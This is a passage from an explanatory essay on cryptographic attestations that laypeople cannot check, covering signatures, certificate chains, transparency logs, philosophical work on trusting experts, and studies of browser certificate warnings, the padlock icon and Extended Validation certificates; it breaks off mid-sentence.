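# Cryptographic attestations that laypeople cannot verify: from browser warnings to AI audits

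## What an attestation proves and what a layperson can check

A cryptographic attestation is a signed statement by a named party or a device that something is true. Websites use attestations to show which company or agency they belong to, some cameras sign the photographs they take, and an AI developer can publish a signed record of a model's test score. The mathematics behind the signature is decades old and very hard to defeat when programmers implement it properly. But nearly everyone who relies on an attestation is a layperson, someone without the training to check the cryptography or the technical claim it protects.

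An attestation can therefore fail even when every calculation is correct, because the public may ignore the result, misread it or refuse to believe it. Finding the point of failure requires knowing exactly what the calculations establish, which an example with one file can show.

### One signed file, from maker to reader

Suppose a laboratory tests a town's drinking water, finds lead below the legal limit and publishes its report. A resident downloads the report from a local news site and wants to know whether it is genuine.

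Before publishing, the laboratory's software computes a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US government's specification for signatures, requires that it be infeasible to find a file that produces a hash chosen in advance, or to find two different files with the same hash. A forger who edits the lead reading therefore gets a different hash.

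The software then signs the hash. The laboratory has a private key that it keeps secret and a mathematically linked public key that it can give to anyone. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of the private key can make and that anyone with the public key can check. The resident's software hashes the downloaded file again and runs this check. If the check passes, the file has not changed since someone signed it with the private key. That person may not work for the laboratory, because a thief with a copy of the key can make signatures that also pass. NIST therefore warns that the security of the whole system depends on keeping private keys secret.

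The resident also needs the right public key. If the key came with the download, a forger could have replaced the report and the key together, and the check would still succeed. For this reason NIST separates verification, the mathematical check, from validation, which adds assurance about who owns the key. NIST points out that without that assurance, anyone with a working key pair can sign a message and claim that it came from the President of the United States.

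A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a certain name. It is issued by a certificate authority, an organisation whose certificates browsers or other software accept. The resident's software may not recognise the authority that certified the laboratory. *RFC 5280* (Cooper, 2008), the internet's technical standard for certificates, explains that the software then looks for a further certificate in which another authority confirms the first authority's key, and so on up the chain. Such chains are necessary because the software starts with only a limited number of authorities' keys.

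The chain ends in a root of trust, a party or device that the user has to trust without further proof. NIST's glossary entry *roots of trust* defines it as "A starting point that is implicitly trusted." The entry *root of trust* in AKIT, an Estonian glossary, reproduces a definition from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, which describes it as a component that must always behave as expected "because its misbehavior cannot be detected".

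Suppose someone steals the laboratory's private key in March, while its certificate runs until December. The authority has to revoke the certificate, or withdraw it early. In the method Cooper describes, the authority publishes a signed and dated list of revoked certificates every hour, day or week, and the resident's software fetches a recent copy. If the list comes out weekly, the certificate may still pass for a week. Checking with an online service instead shortens the delay, but the resident then has to trust that service. The signed list can sit on any server without the resident having to trust the server.

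An authority might also issue a certificate in the laboratory's name to a stranger, through fraud or carelessness. Checking signatures will not expose this, since every signature in the chain is real, but a transparency log might. A transparency log is a public record that people can add to but nobody can secretly change. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling specify such logs for website certificates in *RFC 9162* and note that the same mechanism could hold any kind of data. The log's operator hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash represents the whole log. To prove that the log contains an entry, the operator supplies only the hashes needed to recompute that single hash from the entry, which is about twenty hashes in a log of a million entries. A similarly short proof shows that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's.

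The stranger's certificate still works until somebody notices it. The log lets the laboratory check regularly for new entries, find a certificate it never ordered and have the certificate authority revoke it. A log operator could prevent this by showing the laboratory one version of the log and the resident another, so Laurie and colleagues tell users to treat each log as a trusted third party.

### Five questions

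After these steps, the resident sees a green tick beside the report. How much assurance the tick gives depends on the answers to five questions.

1. Is the signature valid?
2. Whose key made it?
3. Is the signed statement true?
4. Does the statement answer what the person wants to know?
5. Can the person tell a real display of the result from an imitation, and act on it?

A cryptographic check shows whether the signature is valid, and for everyday purposes the result is nearly certain. However, NIST notes that following its standard does not make a particular product secure, and that the standard's algorithms would probably not withstand a large quantum computer.

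Cryptography helps establish whose key it was, but can't do so alone. A certificate carries an authority's claim to the resident intact, but the claim is only as reliable as the authority's checks. Under Cooper's standard, an authority may rely on a technical test showing that the applicant holds the private key, or simply on the applicant's assertion.

Cryptography can prove little about whether the report is true. The laboratory may have mislabelled a bottle, let an instrument drift out of calibration, or lied, and its signature on the false report would be just as valid. Some newer techniques can prove more. A trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor, can sign a statement of which code it runs, and a zero-knowledge proof can show that a computation is correct without revealing its secret inputs. With either, the laboratory might prove that it averaged its readings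 correctly, but not that it labelled the bottle correctly.

A lack of relevance is easier to overlook, because a report can be entirely true and still not answer the reader's question. The water report describes water leaving the treatment plant, but the resident is worried about a kitchen tap at the end of an old pipe that may be made of lead. Similarly, a shopper who wants to know whether a shop is honest can learn from the padlock in the browser's address bar only that the connection is protected.

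The resident never sees the signature, only a security indicator, which is an icon, label or warning that shows the result of a software check. Anyone can fake an indicator such as a green tick. The NIST web page that defines roots of trust has a banner stating that a lock or "https://" means the visitor has safely connected to a .gov site, and a forger could easily copy that banner onto a fake page. Even a genuine warning may leave the resident unsure whether to stop drinking the water, phone the laboratory or download the file again.

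### Trust and trustworthiness

The number of people who trust such a scheme is a poor measure of it, for reasons the philosopher Onora O'Neill has explained. Trust is something people give or withhold, while trustworthiness belongs to whoever receives it, and one often exists without the other. O'Neill gives an example of each case in her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*. Investors, including supposedly canny professionals, entrusted billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, and parents in Britain and Germany refused the MMR vaccine, exposing their own and other people's children to measles. More trust would have made the Madoff affair worse. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill argues that the aim should be trust "intelligently placed and intelligently refused".

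People can trust an attestation too little or too much. One resident dismisses a sound report because they see green ticks everywhere and think they mean nothing. Another takes the tick as proof that the kitchen tap is safe. A publicity campaign for the tick might persuade the first resident, but it would make the second resident's mistake more common.

O'Neill also explains how careful checking can fail to earn trust. Audits and similar systems are meant to give professionals a reason to perform well and to give outsiders evidence for deciding whether to trust them. A system may do the first but give outsiders nothing they can use, and O'Neill argues that it may then even undermine trust. Patients, for instance, sign consent forms that they cannot understand, which protects the hospital from liability but does little to help patients judge. Simplifying the evidence has drawbacks too. School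 league tables are easy to read because they treat marks in all subjects as equivalent, which many people doubt, and a tick leaves out far more than a league table does.

In an earlier lecture, partly reproduced on a University of Cambridge website, O'Neill says that "Where we have guarantees or proofs, we don't need to trust", and adds that guarantees are always incomplete. In the case of the water report, the resident has proof that the signature is valid and needs no trust on that point, but still needs it when it comes to the bottle.

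### How a novice can judge an expert

*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) addresses this problem outside computing. Hardwig believes many things without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He argues that such a belief can be rational, even if the believer could not follow the evidence, because one person can have good reasons to believe that another person has good reasons. He accepts the uncomfortable consequence that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. Experts also depend on others in this way. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how a given number in it was produced.

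Hardwig adds that a chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who has the evidence. A chain of certificates ends in a preinstalled key, so the resident can follow the signatures to the top without reaching anyone who has tested the water.

Hardwig and Almassi disagree about how badly off this leaves the layperson. Hardwig holds that reasons for relying on an expert are not evidence for the expert's claim. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, accepts that laypeople depend on experts but rejects the idea that they have no evidence. On either view, the resident still has to decide which expert to believe.

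In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) considers a novice faced with two experts who disagree. Much of what they assert is esoteric, meaning that the novice cannot check it. Goldman identifies five kinds of evidence the novice might use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, ratings and credentials, signs of interest or bias, and track records.

Arguments are of limited help to a novice, who can notice that one side answers every objection and the other does not, but a practised debater can create the same impression. Each side's interests are easier to discover, and they matter. Goldman cites a comparison by Friedberg and colleagues of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

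On agreement Goldman is more exact. Let H be a claim, X the event that one expert endorses it, and Y the event that a second expert does. The weight of the two endorsements together is

P(X, Y | H) / P(X, Y | not H) = (P(X | H) / P(X | not H)) × (P(Y | X, H) / P(Y | X, not H))

The last factor compares how likely the second expert is to agree with the first when the claim is true and when it is false. If the two probabilities are equal, the factor is 1 and the second endorsement adds nothing. Suppose a hypothetical laboratory calls water safe 90% of the time when it is safe and 30% of the time when it is not. Its report that the water is safe gives a ratio of 3. An equally accurate laboratory that independently tests its own sample and also reports safe water raises the ratio to 9, but a news site that reprints the first report leaves it at 3.

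Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that counting how many experts hold a view is often a bad idea, but he denies that non-independent opinions are worthless in general and argues that Goldman's proof needs an illegitimate assumption. Goldman's algebra does hold for a pure repeater, who only passes on what someone else said. But an editor who chooses carefully which laboratories to reprint adds some information through that choice. Two programs that consult the same list of authorities and both display a tick are much closer to the pure repeater.

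Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, because esoteric claims can become checkable with time. Hardly anyone can work out today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day can look up and see. A resident can't check a report about lead in water this way, because nobody can taste lead. Signatures help a little by tying all of a laboratory's past reports to one key, so the laboratory cannot easily disown the ones that turned out wrong.

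### Delegated verification

In practice, hardly anyone weighs all this for each file. People usually depend on delegated verification, in which software, an expert or an institution does the checking for them. Cooper's standard relies on this delegation. To allow for users' "limitations in sophistication and attentiveness", it leaves them few settings to manage and has software automate the checks.

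Delegating a check moves the need for trust elsewhere. Hardwig describes a patient who asks one doctor about another, and writes that by consulting experts about experts, "I have only extended and refined this reliance". The resident whose file viewer checks the signature relies on the viewer's maker to have written the check correctly and chosen decent authorities, on those authorities to have made their enquiries, and on the screen to show the true result.

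The move can still be a good one. The maker of a popular viewer has a public record, and rivals and security researchers would gladly expose its faults. A layperson can learn about these things without knowing any mathematics. A transparency log also spares the resident from having to pick the right expert in advance. As long as the operator shows everyone the same log, one watcher who finds a false entry and reports it can protect everyone else.

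But a delegate can check only what it has access to. The file viewer, which can test the signature and match the key to a name, has no access to the bottle or to the pipe under the resident's street. For those, the resident needs another kind of delegate, perhaps a second laboratory or an inspector with the right to enter and take a sample. The green tick looks the same whether or not such a delegate exists.

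## Browser warnings about untrusted connections

A web browser does this kind of delegated checking for its user on almost every page. When a check fails, the browser usually can't distinguish an attack from a harmless mistake, so it shows a warning and leaves the decision to the user, who has even less information about the cause.

The checks are part of TLS, the protocol that encrypts traffic between browsers and websites whose addresses begin with https:// (older papers call it SSL). TLS is meant to stop anyone between the two, such as a criminal on a café's Wi-Fi or a government that controls an internet provider, from reading or altering what they exchange. To do this, the browser must first establish whose server is at the other end, because an encrypted connection could still lead to an attacker.

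### What the browser checks

When a customer types in their bank's address, the bank's server replies with its certificate, and usually with the intermediate certificates that link it to a recognised authority. *Here's My Cert, So Trust Me, Maybe?* (Akhawe, Amann and colleagues, 2013) and *Where the Wild Warnings Are* (Acer, Stark and colleagues, 2017) describe what happens next.

1. The browser tries to build a chain of signatures from the bank's certificate to one of the root certificates already on the device.
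2. It compares the name in the certificate with the address the customer asked for.
3. It compares the certificate's dates with the computer's clock.

If all of this succeeds, the browser uses the public key in the certificate to set up the encrypted connection. An attacker who sends a copy of the bank's real certificate cannot complete the connection without the bank's private key.

Each check can fail because of an attack or a mistake. An attacker can write a certificate in the bank's name, but a recognised authority should refuse to sign it, so the browser finds an unknown issuer. A company that writes its own certificate for an internal website causes the same failure. If the attacker instead presents a genuine certificate for a domain they own, the name is wrong. The name is also wrong when an administrator orders a certificate for www.example.com and forgets example.com. An expired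 certificate may only mean that somebody forgot to renew it, but a thief could also be using an old stolen key. Akhawe and Felt found in *Alice in Warningland* (2013) that unknown issuers caused 56% of certificate warnings in Google's Chrome browser, wrong names 25% and expired certificates about 18%.

After any of these failures, the browser shows a full-window warning instead of the page, which is much harder to overlook than a padlock. The user can usually still click through to the site, but any attacker on the connection can then read and change the data sent between the user and the site.

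### How often a warning means an attack

Suppose that 1 connection in 1,000 brings up a warning because of a harmless error, that someone attacks 1 connection in 1,000,000, and that every attack brings up a warning. A million connections will then produce about 1,000 harmless warnings and one real one:

P(attack | warning) = 1 / (1 + 1,000) ≈ 0.1%

A user who clicks through every warning will be unharmed about 999 times in 1,000, and will conclude from experience that warnings mean nothing.

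Harmless errors may be more common than that. Akhawe, Amann and colleagues recorded 3.9 billion connections by about 300,000 people over nine months and checked the certificates with browser code. They found that 1.54% of the connections would have caused a false warning. With the same assumed attack rate, only about 1 warning in 15,400 would be real. The attack rate is a guess, because researchers have no good way to measure it. Acer and colleagues point out that Chrome's error reports don't solve this problem, since an attacker who controls the connection can block them.

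An average also understates the danger to the people most at risk. In 2011, Syrian users saw certificate warnings when their telecom ministry allegedly attacked connections to Facebook. If someone attacks 1 connection in 100 on a particular network, and harmless errors stay at 1 in 1,000, attacks cause about 91% of the warnings there, but the warning page looks the same as it does elsewhere.

### What people do when they see one

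Early experiments suggested that people ignored most warnings. For *Crying Wolf* (2009), Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues surveyed 409 people about the warnings in three browsers, and fewer than half said they would continue to the site. The team then brought 100 people into a laboratory and had warnings interrupt them as they looked up information on websites. According to Akhawe and Felt, who review the study, 90% of those using Firefox 2 or Internet Explorer 7 clicked through a warning on their bank's website, compared with 55% of those using Firefox 3, whose warning took several steps to bypass. The rates were only slightly higher on a university library's website, where much less was at stake.

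People may be less careful in a laboratory, however. When Sotirakopoulos and colleagues repeated the experiment, more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. In a 2007 study by Schechter and colleagues, 53% of all participants clicked through a warning at a bank's website, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did.

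In 2013, Akhawe and Felt measured how often people clicked through warnings during real browsing. Their study covered more than 25 million warnings shown to Chrome and Firefox users who had agreed to share data.

| Type of warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware site | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing site | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Untrusted connection | 33.0% | 70.2% |

The malware and phishing warnings came from a list of known dangerous sites and were almost always right, so it makes sense that people obeyed them more often. False alarms can't easily explain the gap between the two browsers (33% and 70%), though, since both warn about the same kinds of harmless error.

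Part of the gap comes from how often each browser showed the warning. Firefox saved a user's decision to accept a faulty certificate, while Chrome repeated the warning on every visit. Someone who turned back from one faulty site and proceeded to a second one nine times would have a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Chrome also allowed no bypass on some important sites, where people might have been more cautious. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could account for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points. The Firefox figure is also less certain, because it is based on fewer than 11,000 warnings in pre-release versions.

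Chrome users clicked through 81.8% of warnings about unknown certificate issuers, the most common kind, but only 57.4% of those about expired certificates. They also clicked through the unknown-issuer warnings faster. Akhawe and Felt take these differences as a sign of warning fatigue, in which people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it. Users clicked the "Help me understand" button on only 1.6% of Chrome's warnings.

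Technical skill did not seem to make people more careful. In both browsers, people who ran the daily test versions, which are intended for advanced users, clicked through certificate warnings more often than users of the most stable version studied. They may have been better at recognising harmless errors, or just more confident. Teaching the public more about certificates might not make them heed warnings.

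### Obedience without understanding

Felt and other colleagues then tried to write a warning that would help people understand three points (*Improving SSL Warnings*; Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015): the threat comes from someone on the network, not from the website; the user's data on that website is at risk; and a warning about a well-run site, such as a bank's, is more likely to be real. If that failed, they hoped the warning would at least get people to turn back.

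Chrome's existing warning mentioned a certificate from an entity that the computer's operating system did not trust. The new one was titled "Your connection is not private" and had one sentence about attackers who might be trying to steal information such as passwords or credit card details. The team tested this text and the text of four existing browser warnings using 7,537 survey responses.

Participants were asked whether someone who ignored the warning while checking their email might get malware on their computer or have the email read by a hacker. Only 37.7% chose the second answer, which is correct, after reading Chrome's old text. After reading the new text, 49.2% did, about as many as would by guessing. When participants were shown the new warning on Bank of America's website and asked what a hacker might see, 18% correctly chose bank statements, while 65% thought everything on the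 list was at risk, including documents on their computer. People did rate an attack as more likely to succeed while they were banking than while they were watching films, whichever text they read.

The team also tested the warning on users of pre-release versions of Chrome, with more than 4,000 warnings for each design. With the old design, people turned back 30.9% of the time. Changing the text alone raised this to only 32.1%, but changing the layout as well raised it to 58.3%. The new layout had a bright blue button for leaving, and users had to click "Advanced" to find the link for proceeding. After Google released this version to everyone, the share of people who turned back rose from 37% to 62%. It was still 61% several months later, so novelty probably doesn't fully explain the effect.

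The new wording improved understanding a little and hardly changed behaviour, while the layout changed behaviour a great deal. Felt and colleagues say they failed at their main goal, even though millions more people a month were heeding the warning.

They could not tell which warnings had signalled real attacks. Suppose people obey real and false warnings equally often, and the rates in the earlier example hold. For every 1,001 warnings, raising obedience by 25 percentage points would turn people away from 250 more harmless connections and prevent a quarter of an attack on average. People would therefore lose 1,000 harmless visits for each attack prevented. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a lost visit matters and how bad the attack would have been.

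### Herley's case for ignoring warnings

Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research had already argued that for most people it was a bad bargain. In Herley (2009), *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, security advice does more good than harm only if

cost of following the advice < Δp × H

where Δp is the reduction in a person's yearly chance of becoming a victim and H is the harm that a victim suffers. Suppose an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim spends ten hours clearing up. Even advice that prevented every such attack would save the average user six minutes a year, so it should take up no more than about one second a day.

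Herley put the benefit of certificate warnings close to zero. He had found no evidence that a certificate error had ever saved a user from harm. Phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, almost never used certificates at the time, and the few that did had valid ones, so neither kind caused a warning. Herley argued that security experts talk about the worst that could happen, while users respond to what usually happens. He concluded that users were sensible to reject the effort the advice demanded, but not that the advice was wrong or that certificates were useless.

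The usual reply to Herley is that people respond to better warnings. Akhawe and Felt's data show that many users heed warnings, and Chrome's redesigned warning led more of them to do so. These findings count against the view that users are hopelessly careless, which Herley also rejected, but they do not show that users who turn back are better off for it.

Real attacks are a more serious problem for Herley's argument. Felt and colleagues cite the Syrian case and attacks in China on connections to Google and GitHub, a site for sharing software, in which users did see certificate warnings. A dissident who clicks through such a warning could end up in prison. For that person, both the probability and the harm in Herley's formula are far above average, so a calculation for the whole population is little help in deciding what to do.

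Attacks may also be rare partly because warnings exist. Herley notes that phishers preferred having no certificate to risking a warning. If everyone clicked through warnings, intercepting connections would become more profitable, and ignoring warnings would stop being safe. Herley's argument still holds for an ordinary user facing a typical warning, but it is a better reason to reduce false alarms than to abandon the check.

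Individual websites have little incentive to reduce needless warnings. Akhawe and colleagues describe users' attention as a shared resource. Even if a bank manages its certificates perfectly, its customers can learn to click through warnings because of a badly run site elsewhere. Browser makers are in a better position to act because their users see all the warnings.

### Fewer false alarms

Acer and colleagues looked for the causes of these warnings in 361 million error reports that Chrome users volunteered between April 2016 and March 2017. Their software identified a cause for 62.8% of the reports. The cause was the website in about half of these cases, and the user's own device or network in the other half.

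On Windows, a third of reports came from computers with the wrong date or time. A clock that is a month behind makes a new certificate appear not yet valid. On Android phones, 36% of reports came from websites that had failed to send their intermediate certificates. Hotel and airport Wi-Fi systems also caused warnings by redirecting people to a login page whose certificate had the wrong name. Governments ran 65 of the 100 websites whose own errors generated the most reports, so citizens learned to ignore warnings on sites where they might, for example, pay their taxes.

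Google could fix some of this without involving the user. After Chrome for Android began downloading missing intermediate certificates itself, the share of phone warnings caused by those missing certificates fell from 36% to 3%. For wrong clocks, Google replaced the general warning with a message that told people to correct the time and gave them no way to proceed without doing so. Users changed their clock in 53% of these cases, compared with 3.9% when they saw the general warning. The message succeeded where the redesigned warning text had not, probably because it described a problem that a layperson could recognise and fix.

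Acer and colleagues expected their repairs to replace about a quarter of Chrome's certificate warnings. That would spare people many interruptions, but it would raise the share of real warnings in the earlier example only from 0.10% to 0.13%. For half of all warnings to be real, harmless errors would have to become a thousand times rarer.

Automatic renewal removes another cause of warnings, expired certificates. More than half of the expired certificates in the reports had lapsed less than 30 days before, which suggests that many owners were simply late. Software on the server can request and install a new certificate before the old one expires, and the nonprofit authority Let's Encrypt has issued free certificates this way since 2015. Price had also been a problem. Fahl and colleagues asked 755 web developers about certificate errors on their sites, and two-thirds said they had used a faulty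 certificate on purpose, in some cases because a proper one cost money.

Automation does not prevent warnings on computers with the wrong date, and new certificates can cause more of them. When Google replaced its own certificates at short notice in September 2016, warnings on Windows jumped because many computers had slow clocks that still showed a date before the new certificates became valid.

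### Removing the choice

Some websites no longer let users bypass certificate warnings. Under the HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS) standard, a website can require browsers to use only encrypted connections to it for a set period. If a certificate check fails during that period, the warning has no link for proceeding. Browsers also come with a list of such sites, so the rule applies from the first visit. In 2013, Chrome had built-in protection of this kind for sites including Google, PayPal and Twitter. Users could not bypass 20% of Chrome's certificate warnings that year, compared with 1% of Firefox's.

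HSTS also prevents an attack that causes no warning. Herley describes a customer who types http://www.paypal.com and waits for PayPal to redirect them to the encrypted site. The first request is unencrypted, so an attacker can answer it and send the customer to a lookalike address such as www.paypal.com.bad.com. The attacker owns bad.com and can get a valid certificate for the address, so the browser's checks succeed. A browser that already has PayPal's HSTS rule encrypts even the first request.

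HSTS moves the decision from the layperson to the website's operator, who is much better placed to know whether the certificates are in order. A large company that has promised to keep them in order is also less likely to cause a false alarm. But if the operator makes a mistake or the user's clock is wrong, the user cannot reach the site even when there is no attacker.

### Warnings in 2025 and 2026

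Until recently, Chrome opened most sites that lack encryption without asking first. In October 2025, Thompson, Acer and colleagues announced in *HTTPS by default* that Chrome would begin to ask for permission before a user's first visit to any public site without HTTPS. On October 21, 2026, DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues reported in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* that the change now applied to all users by default. Private sites, such as a home router's settings page, were to be exempt at first, according to PPC Land's *Chrome enforces secure connections by default in October 2026*. Chromium's guide for website owners, *Adapting your website for Chrome's "Ask-before-HTTP" warning*, explains that a site that uses encryption can still cause the warning if visitors reach it through an unencrypted redirect.

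Chrome shows this warning because an unencrypted page has no certificate to check. Such pages are seldom under attack, so the warning could cause the same fatigue as the older ones if people saw it often. *Google Chrome is done warning you about insecure websites after the fact* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that Chrome does not repeat the warning for sites a user has approved, and that Google expects most people to see it rarely.

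Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced on December 3 that Chrome intends to stop trusting certificate authorities' keys of a type called ECDSA P-256 on March 15, 2027, as part of the move to cryptography that can withstand quantum computers. Chrome will then show a full-page warning for sites whose certificates depend on such a key, even if the name and dates are correct. Chrome made a similar change in early 2017, when it stopped accepting certificates that used SHA-1, an outdated hashing method. Acer and colleagues found that websites still using it caused 9.4% of all certificate error reports that February and March, and 2.7% by June. Unless website owners replace their certificates in time, the new deadline may cause a similar burst of warnings, nearly all on sites that nobody is attacking.

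## The padlock and the verified company name

For about thirty years, browsers also showed a small padlock beside the website's address when a connection passed these checks. The icon dates from early versions of Netscape, a 1990s browser, according to the Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023), in which Google announced that Chrome would drop it.

A padlock meant that the connection was encrypted and led to the domain in the address bar, but it didn't show who owned that domain. To get the most common kind of certificate, a domain-validated (DV) certificate, an applicant only has to prove control of the domain, which often takes minutes and costs nothing. The owner of a lookalike address can do this too, so visitors to a fake bank site could see a genuine padlock while sending their passwords to a thief over an encrypted connection.

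### What people took the padlock to mean

von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark, in *It builds trust with the customers*, asked 1,880 Chrome users in the United States to pick the padlock's meanings from a list. Most of them (70%) picked the correct answer, that the connection was secure. But 74% picked "the website is secure", and 51% thought it was safe to enter data on the site. Only 11% expected a secure connection and nothing more. Another 59% expected that along with other protections, and 30% expected only other protections, such as safety from phishing.

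Google later quoted the 11% as the share of people who understood the padlock. That standard is strict, because anyone who ticked both the correct answer and the vague "the website is secure" counted as mistaken. The 51% is more worrying because a thief's website can also have a padlock.

Earlier in the survey, the team had shown participants an unfamiliar online shop. When the browser displayed a padlock, 74% said they would probably continue with their order, compared with 50% when it had no icon. Of those shown the padlock, 44% mentioned it when explaining their judgement. Among those who mentioned it, 89% would probably have continued, compared with 63% of those who didn't. Most participants talked about the shop's appearance or content.

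Von Zezschwitz and colleagues acknowledge that people probably think about the padlock more in a survey than when they are shopping. They cite a laboratory study of online banking by Schechter and colleagues in which every participant entered a password even when the padlock and the "https" were missing. They also cite Ma and colleagues, who found that more people clicked on phishing links or gave passwords to phishing sites when the browser displayed signs of HTTPS. If both results hold in daily life, a missing padlock stops few people from entering a password, and a padlock on a phishing site makes people more likely to be deceived.

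### Adding a company name

Extended Validation (EV) certificates, introduced in the mid-2000s, were meant to fill this gap. Before issuing one, a certificate authority checks that the domain belongs to a particular legal entity, usually a registered company. *The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) reports that the process takes days or weeks and costs more than getting a DV certificate. Browsers used to display the company's legal name beside the web address, often in green.

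Under the industry's guidelines, the main purpose of EV is to tell users which legal entity they are dealing with, and fighting phishing is secondary. A phisher should not be able to get an EV certificate in a bank's name, so a customer on a fake site might notice that the name was missing. Under the same guidelines, a certificate does not guarantee that the named company is honest or safe to deal with. Even an honest company's legal name could be confusing, as with the certificate for mint.com, a personal finance site, which named "Intuit Inc."

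As a defence against phishing, EV required customers to notice when the verified company name was missing. Two small laboratory studies had already suggested that they wouldn't. Jackson and colleagues found that the EV display in Internet Explorer 7 did not help their 27 participants detect two kinds of phishing attack, even after some training. In a study by Sobey and colleagues, the 28 participants did not notice the display in Firefox 3.

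### Chrome's experiment

Thompson and colleagues, who worked at Google, tested the display on people during their ordinary browsing. From 15 to 28 January 2019, Chrome hid the company name from a random 1% of users of its stable version and kept it for another 1%. Each group included millions of installations. To people in the first group, every EV website looked just as a perfect copy without an EV certificate would. If they relied on the name, they should have become more cautious.

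| Behaviour on EV websites | Name shown | Name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Forms submitted, per page visit | 43.45% | 43.49% |
| Offers to fill in card details accepted | 55.52% | 55.91% |
| Downloads started, per page visit | 3.77% | 3.44% |
| Page visits ended by closing the tab | 31.64% | 31.58% |
| Site information panel opened, per page visit | 0.25% | 0.02% |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for forms runs from a fall of 0.30 percentage points to a rise of 0.37, so hiding the name probably put people off submitting a form on at most 3 in 1,000 page visits. The result for card details is less precise, and the data are consistent with a fall of up to 1.2 points.

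The information panel opens when someone clicks the padlock or the company name. People who could see the name opened the panel about twelve times as often as people who could not, but a much smaller share of those openings led to an action, such as changing a permission. Per page visit, the two groups took such actions almost equally often. Those who saw the name may have clicked the large label by accident or out of curiosity.

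The team also looked at each of the 20 most popular EV websites separately. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found a clear difference at only one site. People who could not see the name visited it 14.31 times on average, compared with 18.57 times for people who could. The team could not adjust this comparison for how much each person browsed overall.

The data would not have shown some reactions, such as using a throwaway password. Most measurements also combined all EV sites, which could hide an effect on banks, for example. Users could opt out of sending data to Google, so the sample was not truly random. The experiment also imitated a flawless copy of a website. On a fake PayPal page with an obviously wrong address, a missing name might prompt someone to look at the address and spot the fraud. The paper also does not discuss that Chrome hid the name on every EV site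 at once, whereas a phishing victim would see it missing from only one, which might stand out more.

Even so, the name probably did not protect many people. The experiment tested EV where it should have helped most, when the page and the address both looked right, and people carried on as before.

### "Stripe, Inc" of Kentucky

By then, the researcher Ian Carroll had shown that the name could mislead even people who read it. In 2017 he registered a company called Stripe, Inc in Kentucky. The payments company Stripe is incorporated in Delaware, and each American state keeps its own register. Comodo, a large certificate authority, then issued the Kentucky company an EV certificate for the address stripe.ian.sh. *Extended Validation Is Broken* (bram.us, 2018) quotes Carroll as having spent less than an hour and about $177 on this. Willison's *12th December 2017* (2017) lists the costs as $100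 for the company and $77 for the certificate.

Every statement in the certificate was true. Carroll controlled the domain, and the company legally existed under that name. Helme calls the certificate "absolutely valid and properly issued" in *The power to revoke lies with the CA*. But browsers displayed a company's country and not its state, so both companies would have appeared as Stripe, Inc of the US.

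Safari made the problem worse by replacing the web address with the company name. As Willison reports, Carroll pointed out that an attacker would then not need a convincing domain. Many companies can share a name but a domain has only one owner, so Safari was hiding the more reliable identifier. Another researcher got an EV certificate for a company called "Identity Verified", which users could easily have mistaken for a message from the browser.

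Comodo revoked Carroll's certificate in March 2018. The company, since renamed Sectigo, writes in *On Comodo CA’s Recent Revocation of an SSL Certificate for Kentucky-based Stripe* that its senior managers learned of the case only when Carroll complained on social media. Helme argues that Comodo acted because the publicity had embarrassed it. In April another certificate authority issued a certificate to the same Kentucky company. Writing on Mozilla's security mailing list, Hardeman (2018) was "aghast" but conceded that the authority had not technically broken the rules, which Hardeman saw as a serious problem for the value of EV.

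Thompson and colleagues tested whether people would notice if the company name was right but the country was wrong. They showed 592 Americans a PayPal login page and 650 Britons an HSBC one. The company name came with the correct country code, no code, or the code for Mexico, Russia or Brazil. At most 8% of the Americans and 5% of the Britons in any group noticed something odd about the code. One participant wrote, "I never noticed the MX on a PayPal page, but it seems legit." How comfortable people felt logging in did not differ significantly between the groups.

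When people explained why they felt comfortable, no more than 2% in any group mentioned the EV certificate. Americans most often said they knew the website, and Britons most often mentioned the padlock or "https". Nobody in the survey was typing in a real password, but the team argues that the questions probably made people more attentive than usual. If so, even fewer people would notice a false country in daily life.

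The address itself was little more effective. The team showed 1,180 Americans a Google login page at accounts.google.com.amp.tinyurl.com, which belongs to tinyurl.com, not Google. Asked to identify the website, 85% answered Google and only 13% went by the address. Many people seem not to read the domain name, the only name the padlock confirms. Six alternative designs meant to draw attention to the real domain made no significant difference to how comfortable people felt about logging in.

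### The case for EV

Certificate authorities defended EV partly by tightening their procedures. DigiCert (2018) said it compares each new request with the EV certificates it has issued. If another customer already has one for an organisation of that name, DigiCert holds the request and asks that customer to confirm it. DigiCert admitted that the process for settling disputes was not well defined and that the researchers could legitimately obtain certificates for such names. The check also fails if the real company is not a customer, or if the impostor goes to a less careful authority.

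The authorities' main evidence was that criminals seldom used EV certificates. In 2019, staff at Entrust, which sold them, reported finding none on about 3,500 encrypted phishing sites. That is a good reason to trust a site that displays a familiar company name, at least if no other company shares it. It is much less help to someone on a phishing site, who sees no name, because most honest websites have no EV certificate either. In Chrome's experiment, about 6% of page visits were to EV sites. If that is roughly the rate for honest sites, and phishing sites never have the name, then

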